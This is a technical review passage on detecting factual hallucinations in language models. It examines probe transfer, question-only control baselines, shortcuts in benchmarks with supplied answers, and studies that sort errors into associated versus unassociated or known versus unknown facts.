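Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked for two sources of the signal that probes use. They trained probes on 12 models, then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular entities and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure entities. Using separate probes for the two groups raised the AUROC for Llama-3 8B by 0.03–0.04 on each of four datasets.

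This could explain some failures of transfer, because a probe trained on data about famous people would learn a different signal from one trained on data about obscure people. But the sorting rule may create part of the pattern. If blocking the question usually makes the probe predict an error, its prediction will change mainly for answers it first judged correct. Question-anchored cases would then be mostly correct answers, and mostly about popular entities, even if there were only one signal.

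Different causes can produce a large drop even when a probe has learned nothing specific to the dataset. Suppose a probe detects enrichment failures with an AUROC of 0.9 and extraction failures with an AUROC of 0.5. On a dataset where 80% of the errors are enrichment failures, its score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

On a dataset where only 20% are enrichment failures, the same probe scores 0.58. That drop is about as large as the one Vaddi and Vaddi report, so we can't tell from the size of a drop which explanation is right.

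To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the cause of the errors and the dataset independently. They could sort the errors in two recall datasets by cause, using an intervention that doesn't involve the detector, and then train a probe on errors with one cause from one dataset. The probe's scores would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Errors in the test | If the probe learned dataset features | If each cause has its own signal |
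|---|---|---|
| Same cause, same dataset | High | High |
| Same cause, new dataset | Low | High |
| Different cause, same dataset | High | Low |
| Different cause, new dataset | Low | Low |

The tests in the second and third rows can distinguish between the two explanations, and low scores in both would mean that each explanation is partly right. In each test, the right answers would have to come from the same dataset as the wrong ones and match them in relation and in how famous their subjects are. Otherwise, the probe could separate right answers from wrong ones without detecting any cause of error. Vaddi and Vaddi, like Orgad and colleagues, changed the dataset and the kind of error together, so the low scores from both studies belong in the last row, where the two explanations predict the same result.

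## Control experiments: question difficulty, popularity and flawed benchmarks

A failed transfer test suggests that a probe has learned something specific to its training data, but doesn't show what. Control experiments test for such shortcuts directly. Researchers train a second predictor to predict the same model's errors from the question alone. If a probe on the hidden states scores 0.85 and this baseline scores 0.80, most of the probe's performance can be achieved without the hidden states. We should then credit the hidden states only with the 0.05 improvement.

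### What the wording of a question gives away

Seo and colleagues describe several properties of questions that can predict errors. The most obvious is the domain, since models may do much better on some topics than others. On ParaRel, the collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy in individual domains tended towards 0 or 1. The format of a question can also predict errors. On Mintaka, which covers eight subject areas, the model answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 40% of questions that ask for a number.

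Some shortcuts come from faults in the answer key. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" has recalled a true fact, but its answer is labeled a hallucination. A probe trained on such labels may learn to predict an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

Removing these shortcuts by hand would require knowing all of them. Seo and colleagues therefore estimate their combined effect, which they call the approximate question-side effect.

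### Subtracting what the question explains

The researchers used sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector. A small neural network then learned to predict from this vector whether LLaMA-3 would answer correctly. A second network of the same design learned to make the same prediction from LLaMA's own hidden state at the point where the answer begins. The researchers attribute the difference to information about the model:

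added by the hidden state = AUROC(hidden state) − AUROC(question only)

This assumes that the encoder represents a question's topic and format about as well as LLaMA does, but is too small to have stored many of the facts.

On ParaRel, when training and test questions came from the same 15 domains, the result for the 8B model was

0.8876 − 0.8261 = 0.0615

Since guessing scores 0.5, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's lead over guessing. The researchers then tested both predictors on 16 other domains:

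0.7034 − 0.5755 = 0.1279

Here the lead is much smaller, and the question accounts for only 37% of it. These domains seem to correspond to relations, such as a person's field of work, so this also tests transfer to new relations.

The table shows the results for both sizes of LLaMA-3. Each cell gives the AUROC of the hidden-state probe, the AUROC of the question-only baseline and the difference. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, and Explain is the researchers' own set of requests to describe an entity.

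| Test | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.89 / 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.04 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.53 / 0.15 |
| HotpotQA without two-choice questions | 0.73 / 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.55 / 0.15 |
| Mintaka without yes-or-no and numerical questions | 0.76 / 0.64 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.64 / 0.11 |
| Mintaka with the same exclusions, new domains | 0.73 / 0.62 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.12 |
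| Explain, same domains | 0.85 / 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.68 / 0.16 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.58 / 0.09 |

The differences are based on unrounded scores. Two of the paper's differences for the 70B model don't match its scores, so the table shows recalculated values for those two. For example, the paper gives 0.029 for ParaRel with the same domains, but its scores differ by 0.039.

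The hidden state added something in every test, so these probes don't rely entirely on what a small encoder can extract from the question. But it added the least on ParaRel with familiar domains, where the AUROCs in the table are highest.

A simpler signal did at least as well as the probes on ParaRel's new domains. The researchers told the model to answer in one word and averaged its probabilities for the most likely first tokens. This scored 0.73 for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the probes. On familiar domains it scored 0.69 and 0.73, far below the probes, so the probes' advantage there probably depends on having seen those domains in training.

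Seo and colleagues did not apply the question-only control to this signal, because they consider a single number unlikely to carry much information about the question. But a single number can reflect differences in format, since a model may be systematically more confident about some formats than others.

### Why the subtraction can mislead

Seo and colleagues treat a probe's AUROC as roughly the sum of a question part and a model part. AUROCs don't add like this, because a useless signal scores 0.5, not 0, and no combination can exceed 1. Subtracting the question part from the total still measures how much the score improves, but the same information improves a high score less than a low one.

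This could reverse the interpretation of the ParaRel result. Suppose the question and the model supply two independent signals, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If z is the value at which the standard normal distribution reaches a given AUROC, the best combination of the signals satisfies

z(combined)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

For the 8B model on familiar domains, z is 1.21 for the probe and 0.94 for the question, so the model's signal alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78. On new domains, the z values are 0.53 and 0.19, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69. By subtraction, the hidden state appears to contribute twice as much on new domains as on familiar ones, but by this calculation it appears to contribute less. For the 70B model, the calculation gives 0.75 on familiar domains and 0.68 on new ones.

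The two signals are probably not fully independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They still cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that probes make more use of information about the model when the question is less helpful. The Explain results also contradict it, because the difference there shrinks on new domains.

The result of the subtraction also depends on which signal is added first. Shapley analysis normally averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Seo and colleagues present their subtraction as a special case that uses only the order starting with the question. It therefore attributes any information found in both the question and the hidden state entirely to the question.

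The subject's fame is probably part of this overlap. The Explain prompts differ only in the entity's name, so the name is the only useful information the question-only baseline has. It still scored 0.69 for the 8B model. When the researchers trained it on books, films, music and sport and tested it on geography, history, politics and video games, it scored 0.62. The encoder may be detecting how famous the name is, or what kind of thing it refers to.

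If the encoder does register fame, the subtraction can remove real information about recall, because strong enrichment and famous names often occur together. The subtraction is reasonable for testing whether a detector needs access to the model at all, but too strict for testing whether the probe measures enrichment. Even a probe that measured enrichment perfectly would lose the part of its score that could be achieved from the name alone.

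The subtraction could instead overestimate how much information LLaMA's hidden state contains about the model, because the hidden state may represent aspects of the question's difficulty that a small encoder misses.

### A control that found almost nothing

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *FACTCHECKMATE*. They averaged the MLP outputs over a question's tokens at one layer and trained a small classifier on the result to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

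For Llama-2 7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the classifier was correct 72.9% of the time. The researchers then trained another classifier on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and it was correct 52.3% of the time. They concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to their results.

The two studies used very different controls.

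| | Sentence-encoder control | Word-vector control |
|---|---|---|
| What the baseline sees | A vector trained to represent the meaning of the whole question | An average of separate word vectors |
| Questions | Six datasets, some with many domains or formats | One dataset of medical exam questions |
| Training questions | 5,575 for ParaRel | About 1,400 for MedMCQA |
| Result | AUROC of 0.67–0.83 before any shortcuts are removed | 52.3% correct |

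An average of word vectors can show that a question mentions the kidney, but it loses the word order and much of the question's meaning. Later layers encode more about the topic and format. The improvement from 52.3% to 72.9% could therefore come partly from a better representation of the question, even if the later layers add no information about recall.

MedMCQA also offers fewer shortcuts, because its questions share a broad domain and an exam style. When Seo and colleagues tested their baseline on new ParaRel domains, it scored only 0.58 for the 8B model and 0.53 for the 70B model. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because question-only prediction works best when a dataset mixes question types with very different error rates and the same types appear in training and testing.

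The MedMCQA test also had only about 300 questions, so the 52.3% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The test also provides little evidence about the datasets on which shortcuts are more likely. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the classifiers were 80–97% accurate across 15 models at predicting, before the answer began, whether it would be correct.

For Llama-2 7B, the classifier's accuracy on MMLU was 91.9% with the complete question and 91.7% without its last three tokens. It seems unlikely that the recall of individual facts could be so predictable, especially before the question is complete. The classifier may be detecting the exam subject or a regularity in how the researchers formatted or graded the questions. A sentence-encoder baseline on MMLU would test this much better than word vectors on MedMCQA.

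### Predicting a model's knowledge from outside it

In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced PEEK, a method for predicting from outside a language model which facts it knows. They took facts from two large databases, DBP-100k and YAGO310, and wrote them as sentences such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala". They asked language models either whether each statement was true or whether it was false, and counted the fact as known if the model answered correctly. They then trained a linear layer on top of an existing sentence encoder to predict these answers.

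The table gives the AUROC for three models. Each cell lists the result for DBP-100k first, then YAGO310. NV-Embed and Linq are encoders built from language models, while MPNet is an older type of encoder. The predictor in the last row uses the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the responses of all three models.

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
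| NV-Embed | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| Linq | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B hidden states | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

An encoder with no access to GPT-4o mini could predict fairly well which facts the model would affirm. On DBP-100k, all three encoders predicted Llama's responses better than Llama's own hidden states did.

This is an easier task than predicting whether a model will recall a fact. The encoder receives the complete statement, including the object, so it can use the statement's plausibility. A model can also affirm a fact it couldn't have produced unaided. Training and test facts share the same relations, so the encoder may learn which kinds of statement a model tends to reject. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders' training data may have included text generated by GPT models.

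They also tested the method on claims that models had written in biographies and descriptions. NV-Embed distinguished supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.80–0.90 across five models. In this test NV-Embed receives the claim after the model has written it, so the results may partly reflect NV-Embed's own knowledge of the facts.

PEEK shows that the choice of encoder can greatly affect a question-only control. Suppose a probe on GPT-4o mini's hidden states scored 0.88 on DBP-100k. Subtracting MPNet's score of 0.73 would attribute 0.15 to the hidden states, but subtracting NV-Embed's 0.86 would attribute only 0.02. A strong encoder is a stricter test of whether a detector needs access to the model, but a poor test of whether the probe detects recall, because the encoder may have stored the same facts.

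### Testing one model's signals on another model's errors

Another way to control for difficulty is to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. These hidden states contain information about the question, but not about what went wrong inside the first model. If they predict the errors as well as the first model's own hidden states do, the probe is probably using information available in both models, such as how difficult the question is or how well known its subject is.

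The last row of the PEEK table is a test of this kind. Llama's hidden states predicted GPT-4o mini's responses slightly better than Llama's own on DBP-100k (AUROC 0.62 versus 0.61) and much better on YAGO310 (0.80 versus 0.59). If the hidden states mainly revealed what Llama itself could recall, we would expect them to predict Llama's own responses better.

However, some models are more predictable than others. On YAGO310, all six of the study's sentence encoders also had higher AUROCs for GPT-4o mini (0.73–0.83) than for Llama (0.59–0.69). These tests used only 0.1% of each database, and the AUROCs had standard deviations of up to 0.05.

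Tan and colleagues also found that a larger Llama model's hidden states predicted Qwen's errors better than Qwen's own did, probably because the larger model had more factual knowledge.

Alnuhait and colleagues ran a different cross-model test. They trained a classifier on one model's hidden states and applied it unchanged to another's. Its accuracy was between 47.7% and 51.5% for every pair of models. This doesn't show that the signal is specific to each model, because the numbers in two models' hidden states have no common meaning. The hundredth number may be related to grammar in Llama and to geography in Mistral, so a classifier can't be expected to work on both without retraining.

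The results also suggest that the classifier had stopped distinguishing between questions. Its accuracy on Mistral 7B was 51.5% in all ten tests, regardless of which model supplied the training data or how much of the text the classifier saw. A classifier that gave every question the same label would produce this result. A single classifier trained on data from three models was correct on 69–76% of questions from Google searches, but this doesn't show whether it used information specific to each model.

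A more informative test would use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. A predictor of general difficulty would give both models the same risk on each question, so it couldn't identify which one would fail. The question alone might still help predict this if the models had different strengths, for example if one were better at science and the other at history, so this test would also need a question-only baseline.

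### Holding the subject's fame fixed

Seo and colleagues control for question type and domain, but not for how well known the subjects are. There is a serious risk that a detector merely tracks how well known a subject is, because attention weights, for example, can predict this.

The earlier example of 100 famous and 100 obscure people shows why a separate comparison is needed. The model correctly answers 90 questions about famous people and 20 about obscure people. Pairing each of its 110 right answers with each of its 90 wrong answers gives 9,900 pairs, which divide as follows.

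| Right answer about | Wrong answer about | Pairs | Score for a detector that tracks only fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous person | An obscure person | 7,200 | 1 |
| An obscure person | A famous person | 200 | 0 |
| Someone famous | Someone equally famous | 900 | 0.5 |
| Someone obscure | Someone equally obscure | 1,600 | 0.5 |

Only about a quarter of the pairs compare people who are equally well known. If a detector used information about recall as well as popularity and scored 0.6 on those pairs, its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.85 to 0.88. A perfect score on them would raise it to 0.98. A detector that improves only slightly on popularity may therefore still have a useful recall signal, and a high overall AUROC doesn't show that a detector has one.

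Researchers could report the AUROC separately for pairs of questions that ask for the same relation and whose subjects have similar numbers of Wikipedia page views. This would directly test how much predictive power remains after accounting for fame. The control would be imperfect because page views only approximate how often a person appears in the training data, and the birthplaces of two equally famous people may not be equally well documented.

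Comparing several answers to the same question, as Servedio and colleagues did, completely removes differences in question difficulty and popularity, but it can't test a detector that reads only the prompt. For such detectors, the closest equivalent is to compare questions about different but equally famous subjects.

### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

Answers can also contain shortcuts. Many hallucination benchmarks provide a right and a wrong answer to each question instead of using the tested model's own answers. A detector can then score well by recognising differences in wording between the right and wrong answers.

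The highest scores come from tests of this kind. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes had AUROCs of 0.997–0.998 on HaluEval-QA, a benchmark for which a GPT-style model wrote the wrong answers. They scored 0.90–0.92 on TruthfulQA and 0.92–0.96 on FEVER, which consists of true and false claims about Wikipedia topics.

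Each test set contained about 80 items. With 40 right and 40 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.998 means the probe misordered only about three of the 1,600 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Aiersilan seems to have reported the score from whichever layer did best on the test set, which favours the probe, although the results on HaluEval-QA were nearly perfect across a wide range of layers.

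We can learn very little about factual recall from these scores. The tested model didn't generate the answers, and each HaluEval-QA prompt includes a passage with the relevant knowledge. The probe can score well by distinguishing answers that fit the passage from those that don't, or just by detecting how the wrong answers are written. Aiersilan doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the text.

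Another result in the paper makes a shortcut more likely. Aiersilan measured how widely the last answer token spreads its attention in the first layer, averaged over all heads. This measure alone distinguished right from wrong answers on HaluEval-QA with an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention is more concentrated when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and a simple difference in the answers' length or wording could produce the same result. The measure was much less effective on the datasets without a supporting passage.

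The probes also scored 0.998–1.000 on a synthetic dataset of true and false statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same statement with "Berlin". The two versions differ by only one word, so there is no obvious difference in length. But Aiersilan describes only 78 facts with two statements each, which makes 156 statements, whereas the dataset contains 400. It must therefore include repeats or further variations. If it includes repeats, a random split could put the same statement in both the training set and the test set.

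### Does the signal survive on a model's own answers?

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks to measure how much of the methods' performance comes from flawed test data. The tests included 500 question-answering items from HaluEval, so the results bear on the near-perfect scores. However, the paper describes prompts that contain both the right and the wrong answer, whereas Aiersilan gave the model one answer at a time.

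DRIFT is a probe that uses the differences between hidden states in four upper layers. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model generated its own. This suggests that most of the original performance depended on how the benchmark was built, although it is a single comparison with one probe and one model.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested a baseline that uses only word overlap between answers, and it scored 0.98 on HaluEval. They take this as proof that surface wording explains the high scores of other detectors. However, they don't clearly describe what the baseline compares. The printed formula compares the wrong answer with the reference answer, which gives one value per question and can't be used to tell which of two answers is wrong. If they instead compared each answer with the reference, the baseline used the answer key, which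 a real detector wouldn't have.

Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the other results either. SAPLMA, the probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in this study, while Aiersilan's version was almost perfect. If wording made the benchmark easy for every probe, SAPLMA should have scored well in both studies. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.66 in one study and 0.91 in the other, although both tested the same Llama 3.1 8B model. These gaps suggest that the details of the setup affect the results more than the choice of detector does.

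Some of the PARALLAX figures also contradict each other. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in a table meant to verify the highest scores. PARALLAX reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where answers depend on a supplied text, but its main results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

Despite these problems, some internal signals may still predict hallucinations when the benchmark no longer provides the answer. On HaluBench, which the researchers describe as freely generated answers to questions from several domains, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across 12 models. The word-overlap baseline scored 0.77 on the same data, so wording may account for part of their performance.

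The two versions of semantic entropy probes in the study did much worse, scoring between 0.49 and 0.67 across the six benchmarks. Benchmarks with supplied answers aren't a fair test of these probes, because semantic entropy depends only on the model's own answers. It has the same value whether the benchmark supplies "Paris" or "Berlin". Aiersilan uses this to explain why methods based on repeated sampling scored only 0.43–0.54 in the same tests where the linear probes did so well.

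A benchmark for detecting recall failures would have to use answers that the tested model wrote from memory. It would also need two baselines without access to the model's internals, one given only the question and the other given the question and the model's answer but not the answer key.

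## Experiments that sort wrong answers by cause

Even a benchmark built from a model's own answers gives a detector a single score across all the model's errors, so a detector could score well by finding one kind of error while missing another. Cheang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, therefore sorted wrong answers before testing any detectors. They separated associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, from unassociated ones.

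### Blocking attention to the subject

The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They chose relations with a single, easily checked answer, and avoided ones such as citizenship, where a model can often guess the answer from the name. Questions about spouses can have more than one correct answer, because people can marry more than once. If a model names a first wife when the answer key lists the second, it has recalled a true fact, but its answer may count as an associated hallucination.

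For each answer, the researchers ran the model again with attention to the subject blocked and measured how much its prediction changed:

shift = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P is the model's probability distribution for the next token when it can attend to the subject, and Q is the distribution when it can't. The shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q. KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P · ln(P/M) over all tokens. The shift ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 with the subject and 0.1 without it, and the remaining probability always goes to one other token, the shift is 0.28. If the probability of "Chicago" only drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the shift is 0.007.

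An error counts as associated if its shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

This threshold is strict. Some correct answers inevitably fall below the average for correct answers, so an error can depend on the subject as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. With a lower threshold, more errors would count as associated.

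### How detectors do on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error. They used 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers to train each probe, and 200 of each to test it. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits, except in the last row, which comes from one smaller test with five sampled answers per question.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
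|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

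Two of the Mistral rows are uncertain because the paper also gives 0.59 and 0.89 for the subject probe and 0.57 and 0.81 for page views. The LLaMA scores are consistent.

Every detector did much better on unassociated errors. But for LLaMA, page views alone came within 0.07 of the best probe on these errors, so most of that success could come from how obscure the subjects are. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. Among the most-viewed people, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct.

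Associated errors, by contrast, rose from 1% of answers about the least-viewed people to 14% for the most-viewed, roughly in step with correct answers, so page views can't distinguish the two. The "associated" columns are therefore similar to a test that holds the subject's fame fixed. LLaMA's hidden states still scored 0.65 and 0.69 there, which suggests that they contain some information about errors beyond the subject's fame.

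That information might not be about recall. A model may know more birth dates than mothers' names, and because the prompts put the relation before the subject, both hidden states can reflect which relation the prompt asks about. A baseline that uses only the question would show how much this contributes.

The remaining signal for associated errors is too weak to rely on. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe detected 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The probe for associated errors detected 60% of those errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

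### Results that the labels partly guarantee

The attention results follow partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those that change little when the model can't attend to the subject, so a probe on attention to the subject should find them easily. The probe should also struggle to tell associated errors from correct answers, because the researchers selected associated errors for depending heavily on the subject.

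The results for answer probability probably have a similar problem. If a model spreads its probability over many names whether or not it can attend to the subject, blocking that attention will often change its output little. The rule therefore tends to classify uncertain errors as unassociated and confident ones as associated, which would also affect how much sampled answers agree in each group.

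Cheang and colleagues cite another intervention as independent support. When they corrupted the subject's hidden states, the output changed about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. But the subject's hidden states can affect the last position only through attention, so this experiment tests much the same route as the labels.

Other results depend less on the labels. Page views come from outside the model. The probe uses the subject's hidden state, which the model computes before attention carries information from it to the last position. That same state is about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. These results are better evidence that unassociated errors begin with a poorly enriched subject.

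### The same detector, a different mix of errors

A detector's overall AUROC depends on the mix of associated and unassociated errors, just as it does with enrichment and extraction failures. The table shows the overall AUROC for a detector that scores 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones.

| Associated share of errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 |
| 16%, as in LLaMA's answers | 0.89 |
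| 29%, as among LLaMA's most-viewed subjects | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

These figures are illustrative, because the two scores come from probes trained separately, and a single detector would have to handle both kinds of error. Probes trained on a mixture had an AUROC of about 0.8. A benchmark full of obscure people can therefore make a detector look better than it would be for users who mostly ask about famous people.

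The associated share of 16% doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate by Yu and colleagues that 78% of Llama-2 7B's errors were extraction failures, because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues checked whether early layers had promoted the right answer, while Cheang and colleagues checked whether the wrong answer depended on the subject. If a model had stored a person's birthplace but gave a common guess instead, the error would be an extraction failure but not an associated error. The reverse would be true if it answered "Chicago" because of a strong association with Obama, without ever having learned where he was born.

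The thresholds also widen the gap between the figures, because an answer could pass the test for extraction failure fairly easily by chance, whereas the test for associated errors is strict. The models and questions differ too. Llama-2 answered about half of its questions correctly, but LLaMA-3 correctly answered only 29% of the questions about relatives and birth dates. More errors from missing knowledge would lower the share of associated errors.

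### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. They trained one version to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each kind.

The model refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly.

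After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of new questions that had produced the same kind of error, and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated errors.

The researchers attribute this to how the hidden states are arranged. At layer 25, the last-token states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers. Unassociated errors therefore share a pattern that training can link to refusal, while the states for associated errors vary with the subject. The shared pattern may only mean that the model lacks information about the person. Checking whether the wrongly refused questions were mostly about little-known people would help test this.

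### Sorting a probe's verdicts

Luo and colleagues also blocked attention to separate question-anchored from answer-anchored cases, but they looked for changes in a probe's verdict, on right and wrong answers alike. They first measured how much the probe depended on each attention link:

saliency = |A · ∂L/∂A|

A is the attention weight and L is the probe's loss, so the saliency is high when a link has a large attention weight and a small change in that weight would affect the loss. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the scores formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. These peaks are better evidence for two kinds of case than the sorting rule alone, which would produce two groups even if the dependence varied smoothly.

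The researchers then gave the model its own answer without the question. The probe's output changed considerably in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. If the answer is just "Columbia", nobody can tell whether it is right without knowing the question, so a probe whose output stays the same must be using other information, such as how such answers are usually worded. The result is harder to interpret for longer answers because they may repeat the subject, as in one of the paper's examples, which describes Columbia as the home of the South Carolina State House.

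A second probe predicted from the original hidden states whether a case was question-anchored, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.93 across three models and four datasets. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness. But question-anchored cases tend to involve better-known subjects, so the probe may partly be detecting familiarity.

They also used its prediction to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the question before running the error probe. For Llama-3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. Treating the two groups differently can therefore help, even if the groups don't correspond to two causes of error.

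Answer-anchored cases and unassociated hallucinations both often involve obscure subjects. But Luo and colleagues studied what a probe uses to judge an answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues studied what the model uses to produce one, so the two categories may not match. For example, a probe could judge an associated hallucination from its wording alone.

### Errors about facts the model can recall

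Another way to sort errors is to check whether the model can give the right answer under other conditions. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and left out the rest.

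They then put different text before the questions about known facts and asked them again. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then answered incorrectly.

| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request written in the style of a particular person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
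| A story about students taking a test, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it named the Arctic fox. Some of the errors may be correct answers in a different form, because the researchers required an exact match. In a later study with stricter checks, the group discarded 10% to 45% of such errors, deliberately including doubtful cases.

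How to correct an error depends on whether the model knows the fact. Adding another instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of errors about known facts, but only 0.8–3.2% of errors about unknown ones. A better prompt may be enough if the model has stored the fact; otherwise, it needs an outside source.

Internal signals distinguish these cases only moderately well. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the answer classified each answer as correct, wrong about a known fact or wrong about an unknown fact. Its accuracy was about 50% with the milder prompts and 60–70% with the false examples, compared with 33% for guessing.

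Errors about known facts also differed between models. For any two models, the sets of known facts overlapped by about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, where 1 means identical sets. Among the facts in both sets, the models' errors overlapped by only 0.1–0.36. General question difficulty can't explain most of these errors, since a question that causes an error in one model often doesn't cause one in another.

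Models also assign high confidence to some wrong answers about known facts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured confidence using the first token's probability, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from these errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the threshold.

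Any imperfect measure will produce some such errors, so the researchers tested whether these errors were just noise. They compared the confident errors produced by the story about students with those produced by a request in a childlike tone. With semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap was 7–27%, compared with 3–11% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors therefore recur more often than by chance, but most of those found with one prompt were not confident errors with the other.

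*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by two separate properties, whether the model has stored the right answer and how confident it is in its wrong one. A detector based on semantic entropy can miss a confident error whether or not the right answer is stored.

These errors about known facts resemble what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, which are wrong answers to questions the model answers correctly under at least one other condition. They use the term confabulations for cases where the model is wrong under every condition. Detectors that use internal signals were better at finding confabulations than semantic illusions, however many variations the researchers used. This difference fits the results of Cheang and colleagues if confabulations more often involve missing knowledge.

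An error's category can also depend on the model. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides errors into two types, Ghost and Flickering, using a rule that depends on which answers count as equivalent. The masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream both got 347 questions wrong, but the error type differed between the models on 57% of them. The type in one model was little help in predicting the type in the other. Dream's errors were Ghost on 27% of the questions where LLaDA's were Ghost and on 17% of those where LLaDA's were Flickering.

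### Facts a model knows but doesn't apply

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use facts that they can recall when asked about them separately. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose the right scientist, and two separate questions test whether it knows how that fact applies to each scientist.

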